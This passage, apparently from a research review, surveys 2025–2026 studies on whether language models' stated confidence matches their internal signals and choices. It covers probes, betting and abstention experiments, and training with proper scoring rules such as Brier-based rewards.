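Many of these researchers believe that models know how likely they are to be right but misreport it. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, interprets the work of Kumaran and colleagues, Miao and Ungar, and Zhao and colleagues as evidence of a "readout failure". In Cacioli's own measurements, Gemma 3 4B gave almost all its answers near-maximum confidence, which separated right answers from wrong ones little better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Probes on the model's activations did better, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.84.

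The probes may instead find information that the model never uses as a credence. Researchers train these probes to predict which answers were right, so the probes learn to use anything in the activations that predicts success, such as an obscure name or a long question. Similarly, a blood test can predict a patient's risk of heart disease even if the patient has no belief about that risk. Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could read both correctness and stated confidence at positions where steering had no effect, so information can be present where the model doesn't use it for its report.

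If a probe reads a model's private assessment of its own answer, it should predict that model's success better than a probe on a different model does. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving three models of similar size the same questions and training probes to predict one model's success from its own activations or from another's. Across all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. Much of what the probes detected was therefore question difficulty, which any competent model can represent.

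But the models were either both right or both wrong on 75% to 80% of questions, which could have hidden any private signal. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations then had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, and no advantage on mathematics. Models seem to hold some private information about whether they can recall a fact, though much less than the probes' overall scores suggest.

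*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates difficulty from self-assessment in another way, using models that pass text through the same layers several times. Across different questions, features of the question predicted correctness about as well as the activations did. But the activations also held information about correctness when two answers to the same question were compared, and the question's difficulty can't explain that.

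Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give the clearest example of a model whose answers don't reflect information it has computed. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe could still separate valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's output score for "yes" minus its score for "no" had an AUROC of 0.89, so most of this information had reached the output scores, but a constant bias towards "yes" kept it from affecting the answers. Correcting for the bias raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect.

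The worked examples matter most for the dispute because they show that the model itself could use the information. The case also shows that the probability of "yes" can be a misleading measure of credence, since it would have assigned this model a high credence in every conclusion. In the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 above that of the output scores, so the probe found almost nothing that the output scores missed. When models wrote ordinary answers instead of "yes" or "no", Villuri and colleagues could use ten features of the visible text to match or beat probes. They argue that experiments on such answers can't establish that a model knows more than it shows.

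Other results make it doubtful that the probes measure one general credence. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained to detect errors transferred only between tasks that need similar skills. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard, a single measure of credence should work across subjects.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that when a model gives a false answer based on associations it has learned, its activations look much like those for a correct answer. Standard detection methods therefore fail on these errors, but they work on errors that have no such basis. This is a weakness in an error detector, but we would expect it in a measure of credence, since an agent can be sure of something false. A probe that detected every confident error would be more useful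 to a user, but it could not be measuring what the model believes.

The same point applies to a later experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), which again probed the position just after the answer, this time in Gemma 4 31B. One probe predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Another predicted whether the model would later stand by the answer or withdraw it with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen that choice. The two probes' directions were again nearly at right angles. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, not an estimate that the answer is correct.

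These could both be true. An agent acts on its credences even when they are mistaken, so a credence should predict the agent's decisions better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran tried to rule out this explanation by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted the model's decisions but not its accuracy. Mistaken confidence would produce the same result, because the errors in a credence influence decisions as much as the accurate part does. A model's stated confidence could then be a fairly faithful report of a poor credence, and the probes' better estimates would be information that the model fails to use.

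The evidence for misreporting is therefore strongest when researchers can show that the model uses the information elsewhere, as in Villuri and colleagues' worked examples. Better calibration alone is weak evidence, since any predictor trained on past outcomes should have it. GLM-4.5-Air's advantage in ranking is stronger evidence than better calibration but weaker than the worked examples, because it shows that the activations hold information the stated number lacks, but not that the model uses it.

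One way to avoid the problem is to measure confidence without training on correct answers. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) steers a model with increasing strength and records how much steering it takes to change the answer. If weak steering is enough, the method counts the model as uncertain. A wrong but firmly held answer would take strong steering to change, so it would count as confident, as a measure of credence requires.

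## Choice experiments on whether models act on their confidence

Probes and steering require access to a network's activations, which outsiders lack for most commercial models, but anyone can observe an agent's choices and compare them with what it says. An agent that claims to be 70% sure of an answer should accept some bets on it and refuse others.

### Betting as a measure of credence

In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti independently proposed that the bets people accept reveal their credences. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. To someone with credence 0.7 in rain, the ticket is worth 70 cents on average, so they should buy it at 60 cents and refuse it at 80. An observer can infer the person's credence from the price at which they stop buying, without asking how confident they are.

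The method assumes that the person wants the money, values each extra dollar equally and expects to be paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* records the objection that a fair price may measure someone's credence that the event will happen and the prize will be paid, which could be much lower than their credence in the event alone if nobody can verify it. Language models usually receive no prize, so experimenters offer points or dollars in the prompt and assume that the model will choose as if it wanted them.

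### The threshold for answering

Most of these experiments let a model bet on its own answer. A right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and abstaining scores 0, as in Ghosh and colleagues' answer-or-pass format, where c was 2. An agent with credence p in its answer expects p − c(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

When the penalty for a wrong answer is c = 1, the threshold for answering is 1/2, and when c = 9 it is 9/10. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give these two pairs of penalty and threshold as examples of confidence targets that a test could announce. An agent with credence 0.7 should answer when c = 1, because it expects to gain 0.4 points, and abstain when c = 9, because it expects to lose 2 points by answering.

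A single choice gives only an upper or lower bound on the agent's credence, but several choices can narrow it to a range. If an agent answers when the penalty c is 3 and abstains when it is 9, its credence is between 0.75 and 0.9, and a stated confidence of 95% would not match its choices. Choices can also be checked for consistency without a stated confidence, because an agent whose credence stays fixed cannot sensibly abstain on a question under a small penalty and then answer it under a larger one.

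*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the scoring rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model knows its chance of being right. An agent that is certain of a false answer should still give it, however large the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Answering under rising penalties

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) applied the threshold to ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions were very hard expert questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), science questions from GPQA, and school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Each prompt stated the scoring rule, with a penalty between 0.1 and 100, and asked for an answer with a confidence level or the word "ABSTAIN". The researchers then checked whether each decision was the one the model's stated confidence called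 for.

The models almost never abstained, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty, which is appropriate because the penalty doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. The table shows results on HLE for five of the models, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + c to make them comparable across penalties.

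| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit stated confidence | Actual score | Score if decisions had followed stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |

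At a penalty of 10, the threshold is already 0.91, so a model that is 67% confident on average should abstain from most questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the best fit in the table, but only because it often stated enough confidence to justify answering, even though it was usually wrong. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and always answered would fit perfectly.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude from the last column that models have useful information about their uncertainty but fail to act on it. The improvement is large, but all ten models would still have scored below zero, the score for abstaining from every question. Most of the gain on HLE therefore comes from answering less often, so it is little evidence of whether stated confidence is a good guide to which questions to answer.

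On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.81 but was right about 97% of the time. Under high penalties, only 2% of its decisions fit its stated confidence, yet it scored slightly higher than it would have by following that confidence. These results are consistent with the model having a high credence and understating it, but a model that answers everything would also do well on easy questions.

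The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to use their confidence and to abstain if they were not confident enough, but it made almost no difference. They attribute the result to a deep-seated tendency to answer, and suggest that current training and leaderboards don't produce models that respond to risk. The wording may have contributed, because both prompts also told the model to "Provide your best answer", which a model could take as an instruction to answer. Models responded more in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025), which told them about penalties of up to 8 points on multiple-choice questions. Frontier models of the time refused more often as the penalty grew, though they didn't follow the best strategy.

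### Internal confidence as a cause of abstention

Two months later, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reported that confidence does affect whether models abstain. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B a thousand four-option factual questions in four phases.

In Phase 1, the models could not abstain. The researchers recorded the token probability of the chosen answer, rescaled to match accuracy on other questions, and separately asked each model to rate its confidence in words. Abstaining had not yet been mentioned, so the option to abstain could not have influenced these measurements.

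Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and advised the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in its Phase 1 token confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 0.77. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of question difficulty, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or features of the question's wording. But confidence alone still left a lot unexplained, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 means no improvement over always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 means perfect prediction.

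In Phase 3, the researchers steered Gemma's activations towards high or low confidence on 500 questions. Gemma abstained on 28% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. They attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between the abstain option and the real answers, and 26% to a change in how confidence translated into a decision.

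The large swing shows that the steered activations control abstention, but it is less clear that they represent confidence. The researchers built the steering pattern by comparing cases where the best answer was far more probable than the abstain option with cases where it was not, so the pattern could include a general inclination to answer. The 67% figure also partly follows from the setup, because a model that picks its most probable option will abstain exactly when the abstain option becomes more probable than the best answer.

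A later experiment by Kumaran avoids part of this problem. Kumaran took a pattern for stated confidence from runs in which Gemma 4 31B had no option to abstain, removed whatever the pattern shared with token probability, and used the rest to steer the model. Steering towards low confidence still made the model abstain more.

In Phase 4, models were told to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its Phase 1 confidence affected whether it abstained about as much as the threshold did. But it was much too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%.

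With the prompt that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They also left out a Llama model that had abstained only 4% of the time in Phase 2. The results therefore describe how confidence affects abstention in models whose prompts already made them abstain.

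### Whether the two results conflict

In January, Wang, Zhou and colleagues concluded that models don't turn their confidence into decisions. In March, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues concluded that they do. Both can be right, because the first study tested whether models abstain at the correct point for a given penalty, and the second tested whether they abstain more on answers they are less sure of. For example, if an agent abstains whenever its credence is below 0.3, whatever the penalty, its credence completely determines its choices. But when c = 9, it answers every question on which its credence is between 0.3 and 0.9, although it should abstain.

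The studies also compared choices with different kinds of confidence, the January study with stated confidence and the March study mainly with token probabilities and activations. The March study found a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4 between token confidence and confidence ratings in words. A model's choices could therefore follow its internal confidence and depart from the number it states, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. If that happens, the stated numbers are unfaithful and the choices are a better guide to the model's credence.

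However, stated confidence is more closely tied to choices than this explanation allows. In the March study, it predicted abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token confidence. Kumaran then tested four reasoning models on four sets of questions, one of them HLE. Each model answered, rated its confidence, and later decided whether to give its answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". In 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

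The difference in instructions is probably more important. The March prompts urged caution or stated the threshold, while the January prompts asked for the model's best answer, and the model had to work out the threshold from the penalty. Together, the results suggest that confidence influences which questions a model abstains on, but that announcing a penalty does little to change how much confidence it requires to answer.

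### The value of a hedge in a gamble

Choices can also show which probability a model treats as equivalent to a hedge. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) had seven models choose between two chances to win $100, one stated as a number and the other only as a hedge, such as "likely to win $100". The number ranged from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. The researchers repeated each choice 256 times and estimated the probability at which the model would choose each option half the time. For example, if a model chose the numerical option 96 times at 65% and 160 times at 75%, they would estimate that it treated the hedge as a 70% chance.

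Because both options offer the same prize, the model's choice does not depend on how much it values $100 or whether it generally likes risk. This is an advantage over the abstention experiments. The table shows the values of four hedges, in percent, beside the human readings that the researchers took from Belem and colleagues.

| | Almost certain | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
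| People | 95 | 80 | 60 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 42 | 36 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 58 | 52 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92 | 42 | 38 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 65 | 55 | 3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 98 | 50 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 46 | 4 | 3 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues say that the models order the hedges consistently and value them broadly in line with human readings. That is true of "almost certain" but hard to accept for the other words. The models valued "likely" at anywhere from 5% to 65%, always below the human figure. Qwen2.5-7B valued "unlikely" four times as highly as "likely". GPT-5-mini preferred a 5% chance of winning to a "possible" one more than half the time.

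The values may be low because models have learned to prefer a known chance to an unknown one, as people often do. That could lower the value of every hedge, but it wouldn't make "unlikely" worth more than "likely". The conditions may also have contributed. The open-weight models had to choose without reasoning, and the other two could reason but were forbidden to calculate expected values.

The table may understate the instability, because the researchers had discarded an earlier set of longer hedges that gave erratic results. With some of those, a model switched back and forth between the options as the numerical chance rose, so the hedge had no single value. Qwen2.5-7B also chose a 15% chance of winning over a prize described as "extremely certain".

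The researchers then tested whether models treated a hedge like its estimated percentage. In a separate set of 35 gambles, they replaced the percentages with pairs of hedges and compared the models' choices. From these choices they estimated how heavily each model weighed losses relative to equal gains. Qwen2.5-32B's estimated loss weight was 1.2 with percentages and between 1.0 and 2.0 with hedges, depending on which options contained them. Mistral's was 0.6 with percentages and between 0.01 and 2.3 with hedges. Some hedges only roughly matched the percentages they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" and "almost certain" replaced 10% and 90%, although their estimated values, scaled to sum to 100%, were 32% and 68%.

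The experimenters supplied the hedges, as in the vocabulary tests. To test a model's own use of "likely", a researcher would have to let the model hedge its answer and then offer it a bet on that answer.

### Attitudes to risk and habits of answering

A choice depends on what an agent wants as well as what it believes, so a surprising choice doesn't have to come from a surprising credence. Suppose an agent weighs losses L times as heavily as gains. The threshold for answering becomes

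p > Lc / (1 + Lc)

Wang, Lin and colleagues cite an estimate of L = 2.63 for people, which raises the threshold at c = 1 from 0.50 to 0.72, so someone who abstains with a credence of 0.6 may simply dislike losing. Estimates of L for the seven models ranged from 0.01 to 4.00, and the theory behind these estimates poorly described the choices of two models. An experimenter therefore can't apply the same correction to every model.

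Attitudes to loss are a less convincing explanation when a model ignores the penalty. Even with L = 0.01, the threshold reaches 0.5 at c = 100. GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of 0.51 on HLE, so it should have abstained on many questions at that penalty. Models that answer almost everything are more likely to be answering out of habit or treating the points as irrelevant.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) measured how much abstention depends on the wording of the prompt. Moon took 12 training stages of four small open models and told them to abstain if their probability of being correct was below a threshold t. Abstaining scored t points, a right answer 1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering was worthwhile only if that probability was above t. At t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer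 or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

Without the added line, models also failed the consistency check on an average of 13.5% of the questions, abstaining at one threshold and answering at a higher one. A model with a fixed credence and a fixed attitude to risk would not do this, though the announced threshold might have changed the model's credence.

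The models could have failed because they didn't know how likely they were to be right. Moon tested this by showing them their own answers, each with a stated probability of being correct. On a scale of responsiveness to the threshold, from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following the rule), the models averaged 0.04, so they applied the rule poorly even when given the probability. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 on this test, but the threshold still had little effect when they had to judge their own answers. Stronger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored less than they would have by always abstaining.

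A model might also abstain because a question looks hard, without assessing its own answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) uses the Delegate Game, a task in which models choose which questions to answer themselves, designed to discourage reliance on such cues. Kumaran found evidence that Gemma 4 31B used more than the question's apparent difficulty. A probe on its activations predicted whether it would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question and 0.94 just after it had answered.

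Equal prizes could remove some of these influences from tests of a model's own answers. A researcher could let the model choose between 10 points if its answer is right and a 70% chance of 10 points. Neither option involves a loss or an abstention, so loss aversion and a habit of answering would not favour either. A model that states 90% confidence but takes the 70% chance has probably overstated its credence, unless it prefers known chances to unknown ones or doesn't care about the points.

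## Prompting and training experiments to improve the match

Offering a model points in a prompt may not influence its answers. Training doesn't rely on the model responding to such an incentive, because it adjusts the network until the outputs score well. Developers who want honest confidence reports therefore need a score that honest reports maximise, but the scores they use most often lack this property.

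### Why a proper scoring rule favours the truth

Suppose an agent has credence p in its answer and reports q. Under the Brier score it loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so it expects to lose

L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The slope of this curve is 2(q − p). Raising the report q reduces the expected loss when q is below p and increases it when q is above p, so the loss is lowest at q = p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

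Other penalties look just as reasonable but aren't proper. If the penalty is the distance between the agent's report and the outcome, the agent loses 1 − q for a right answer and q for a wrong one, so it expects to lose p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the agent reports 1 instead of 0.7.

| Report, with a credence of 0.7 | Expected Brier loss | Expected linear loss |
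|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

An agent trained with a linear penalty learns to report 100% when it is 70% sure and 0% when it is 30% sure.

The p in these formulas can stand for either the agent's credence or the share of its answers that are right. When an agent works out its own best report, p is its credence, and a proper rule makes honesty the best policy. Training compares reports with what happened, not with the agent's credence, so over many questions it pushes them towards the share of answers that were right. If an agent has a credence of 0.9 in each of a group of answers and 60% of them are right, training pushes its reports towards 60%, even though the agent would calculate that 90% is its best report.

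### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", regardless of the model's stated confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that an agent facing such a test should never abstain, whatever it believes. A guess at a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, may still score such an admission below a fair answer that contains an invented fact.

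OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini is two percentage points more accurate, but if each right answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost a point, it would score −51 per hundred questions, compared with −4 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

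Kalai and colleagues propose that established tests announce a penalty for errors, because adding a few honesty tests would have little influence while hundreds of others reward guessing. Models often don't adjust their answers to a penalty stated in a prompt if they weren't trained with one, so the proposal depends on developers training them to do so.

The formal result covers abstention, not hedging. A grader that marks "I think it was 1961" as correct gives a model no reason to include or drop the "I think", so the wording can change during training without affecting the score. The usual reward for training reasoning models, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, has the same problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63%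 of them right, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, exactly the figures it would get by claiming 100% confidence every time.

### Prompts that ask for reflection

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) began by testing how much ordinary prompts help, using 16 models, ten datasets and the faithfulness score averaged over levels of internal confidence. With no request for hedging, the models' average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54. Choosing the best of five prompts for each dataset raised them to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of a request to hedge made little difference, and twelve more elaborate strategies, such as worked examples and personas, added at most 0.08 to a model's average.

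These scores are low, since a model could score 0.75 by calling every answer "about even" regardless of its internal confidence. Liu and colleagues also correlated each model's average decisiveness with its average internal confidence across datasets and prompts. The correlation was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models.

The survey also shows that faithfulness and calibration do not always improve together. For four models of the Tülu family, a larger gap between internal confidence and accuracy went with a higher faithfulness score, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.58. Two methods designed to improve calibration, SAR and Fact-and-Reflection, lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. Such low scores are hard to interpret, because unvarying wording should score at least 0.5 if a model's confidence covers the whole range. SAR estimates confidence, so the drop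 may reflect its estimates more than the models' wording.

MetaFaith is a method for writing prompts. A strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, writes a system prompt for the answering model. The prompt describes that model as highly aware of its own uncertainty, or instructs it to reflect on that uncertainty before answering. The most successful version adds examples of hedging language. The table gives faithfulness scores on PopQA, averaged over the two prompt writers.

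| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging examples only | Examples plus self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The language about self-awareness helps every model, and Liu and colleagues conclude that it is crucial, but half to four-fifths of the improvement remains without it. Much of the gain may come from using a wider range of hedges or from softening every answer, rather than from hedging the answers a model is less sure of.

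The method worked with the same prompts on all ten datasets and hardly changed accuracy. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the simple request 83% of the time. Their preference is evidence that the answers were more useful, but it doesn't measure whether the hedges matched the model's confidence.

### Training on a model's own consistency

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a review from November 2026, lists several training methods that aim for calibration and only two methods, MetaFaith and a later one, that aim for agreement with repeated sampling. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, October 2025) presents Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which also aims for agreement with repeated sampling.

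In one experiment, researchers sampled ten answers from a model to each of 5,654 PopQA questions. They scored each answer's consistency as the share of the other answers that did not contradict it, then added a hedge to match the score. Answers scoring above 0.9 got "certain", those between 0.55 and 0.70 got "likely", and those at or below 0.1 got "impossible". They then trained the model to reproduce its own answers with the hedges added. The procedure uses no answer key, and it is meant to change only how the model words its answers, not how often it gives each one.

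The best version, which worked the hedge into the sentence, raised the averaged faithfulness score from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79 in three open models. Adding the hedge as a separate sentence, such as "It is likely", worked less well. Eikema and colleagues also trained an attachment to the network that predicts consistency as a number instead of using hedges, and it scored 0.81 on PopQA. Hedging in words therefore scored not much lower than predicting a number.

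A score of 0.79 is only just above what a model could get by using the same wording every time, so the examples matter as evidence. Asked who directed *Anything Else*, the tuned OLMo 2 13B model said in different samples that it was "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely" to be Woody Allen. In another sample it produced the nonsense name Hartman Genus and called that "almost impossible". The question was the same each time, so the model's stated confidence depended on the answer as well as the difficulty of the question.

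The example also shows a problem with the vocabulary. On PopQA, that model described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible". When a user asks who directed *Two of Us* and the model replies that it is almost impossible that Roger Michell did, the user will think the model is ruling him out, when it is actually offering his name as a weak guess. This wording scores well on the measure because a phrase that conveys a low probability matches the answer's low consistency, but "I don't know" would serve the user better.

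Eikema and colleagues checked whether the training had changed anything in the model's answers besides the hedging. They grouped 20 answers from the original model and 20 from the tuned one by meaning, and found that the two sets differed little more than two sets from the original model did. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points. As they acknowledge, the method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong, because if all ten sampled answers give the same false name, the training text presents that name as certain.

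A successor, *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), found that after Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's wording still did not match its internal confidence when that confidence was low. Its own method averaged 0.82 with the same model on a version of the same score.

### A Brier term in the reward

Damani and colleagues returned to outcomes. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model reason, answer, analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on q. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

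p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is smallest when the model reports q = p. That leaves p², which grows with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are needed, because under the Brier loss alone a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence in it. The scoring rule matters too. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its loss, −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one at stated confidence q, has no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier loss, an honest report with p = 0.5 would get an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would get 0. The wrong answer would get the higher reward for every p below about 0.65. The Brier loss can't exceed 1, so the reward for a correct answer always outweighs any gain from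 deliberately answering wrongly.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B after training on the multi-paragraph questions from the HotpotQA dataset, including results on six other question sets it was not trained on.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
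| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would match RLCR's ECE of 0.03, so that result is less impressive than it looks. Such a model's Brier score would be 0.235, compared with 0.21 for RLCR and 0.37 for the model trained only for correctness. Lowering average confidence would therefore produce most of the improvement in Brier score. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that RLCR taught the model to distinguish its good answers from its bad ones.

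On HotpotQA, the model trained only for correctness already had some ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but its stated confidence didn't reflect it. The average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level.

Damani and colleagues also separated the effect of the reward from that of reflection. When they told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write such an analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The reward therefore improved calibration far more than the request to reflect did.

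RLCR also made the model's confidence more coherent. When the model gave several incompatible answers to a HotpotQA question across samples, its average confidences in them summed to about 1, as credences should. On other datasets the sums still exceeded 1, but by less than with ordinary training. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) keeps the Brier reward and also has the model state its confidence during its reasoning.

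### Separate rewards for the answer and the report

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, and Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, argue that this creates a conflict between improving accuracy and improving calibration. Suppose a model is overconfident on average but somewhat more confident when it is right. A training step that makes right answers more common also favours confident responses, while better calibration requires lower confidence. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof that the best policy is both accurate and calibrated, because the conflict arises during training and only while the model is overconfident.

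Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) applies the reward for correctness only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the tokens that state confidence. The model attempts each question eight times. The target for the confidence stated in each attempt is the average of the share of the eight attempts that were correct and that attempt's own result (1 if correct, 0 if not).

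| Qwen3-8B, average of five mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Ma and colleagues stress RLCR's loss of accuracy, which was 7 points on one set of competition problems. Averaged over the five tests, however, RLCR scored less than 1 point below the correctness-only model when both had to state a confidence. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state one, so the request itself seems to lower accuracy by about 3 points, a loss that DCPO avoids. DCPO's main advantage is therefore accuracy. With the larger Qwen3-14B, it was right about 5 points more often than RLCR, while the two methods were almost equally well calibrated, with average ECEs of 0.135 for DCPO and 0.140 for RLCR.

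DCPO's confidence reward has a theoretical flaw because it uses the linear penalty. Suppose the model gets a question right in 70% of attempts and can't tell which attempts are right. Its target confidence is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Because right answers outnumber wrong ones, the model minimizes its average penalty by reporting 0.85, although an honest report would be 0.70. At a 30% success rate, it would do best by reporting 0.15 rather than 0.30. Ma and colleagues' proof assumes a proper scoring rule, so it does not cover the penalty they used. In practice, DCPO still produced much better calibration than ordinary training, perhaps because the model can often tell which attempts are right.

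Using the success rate of a group of attempts as the target also confuses how well the model does on a question with its credence in a particular answer. Suppose six of the eight attempts give the right answer, 12, and two give 15. A target based on the group alone would teach the model to put 75% on each of these incompatible answers. DCPO's mixed target gives 0.875 for 12 and 0.375 for 15, which still sum to more than 1. Removing the result of the particular attempt from the target raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.209.

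### A failed attempt and its rescue

In April 2026, Cacioli tried a simpler approach with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. Cacioli planned to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, convert the number of right answers into a percentage from 5% to 95%, and train the model to state that percentage after its most common answer. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria before collecting the evaluation data.

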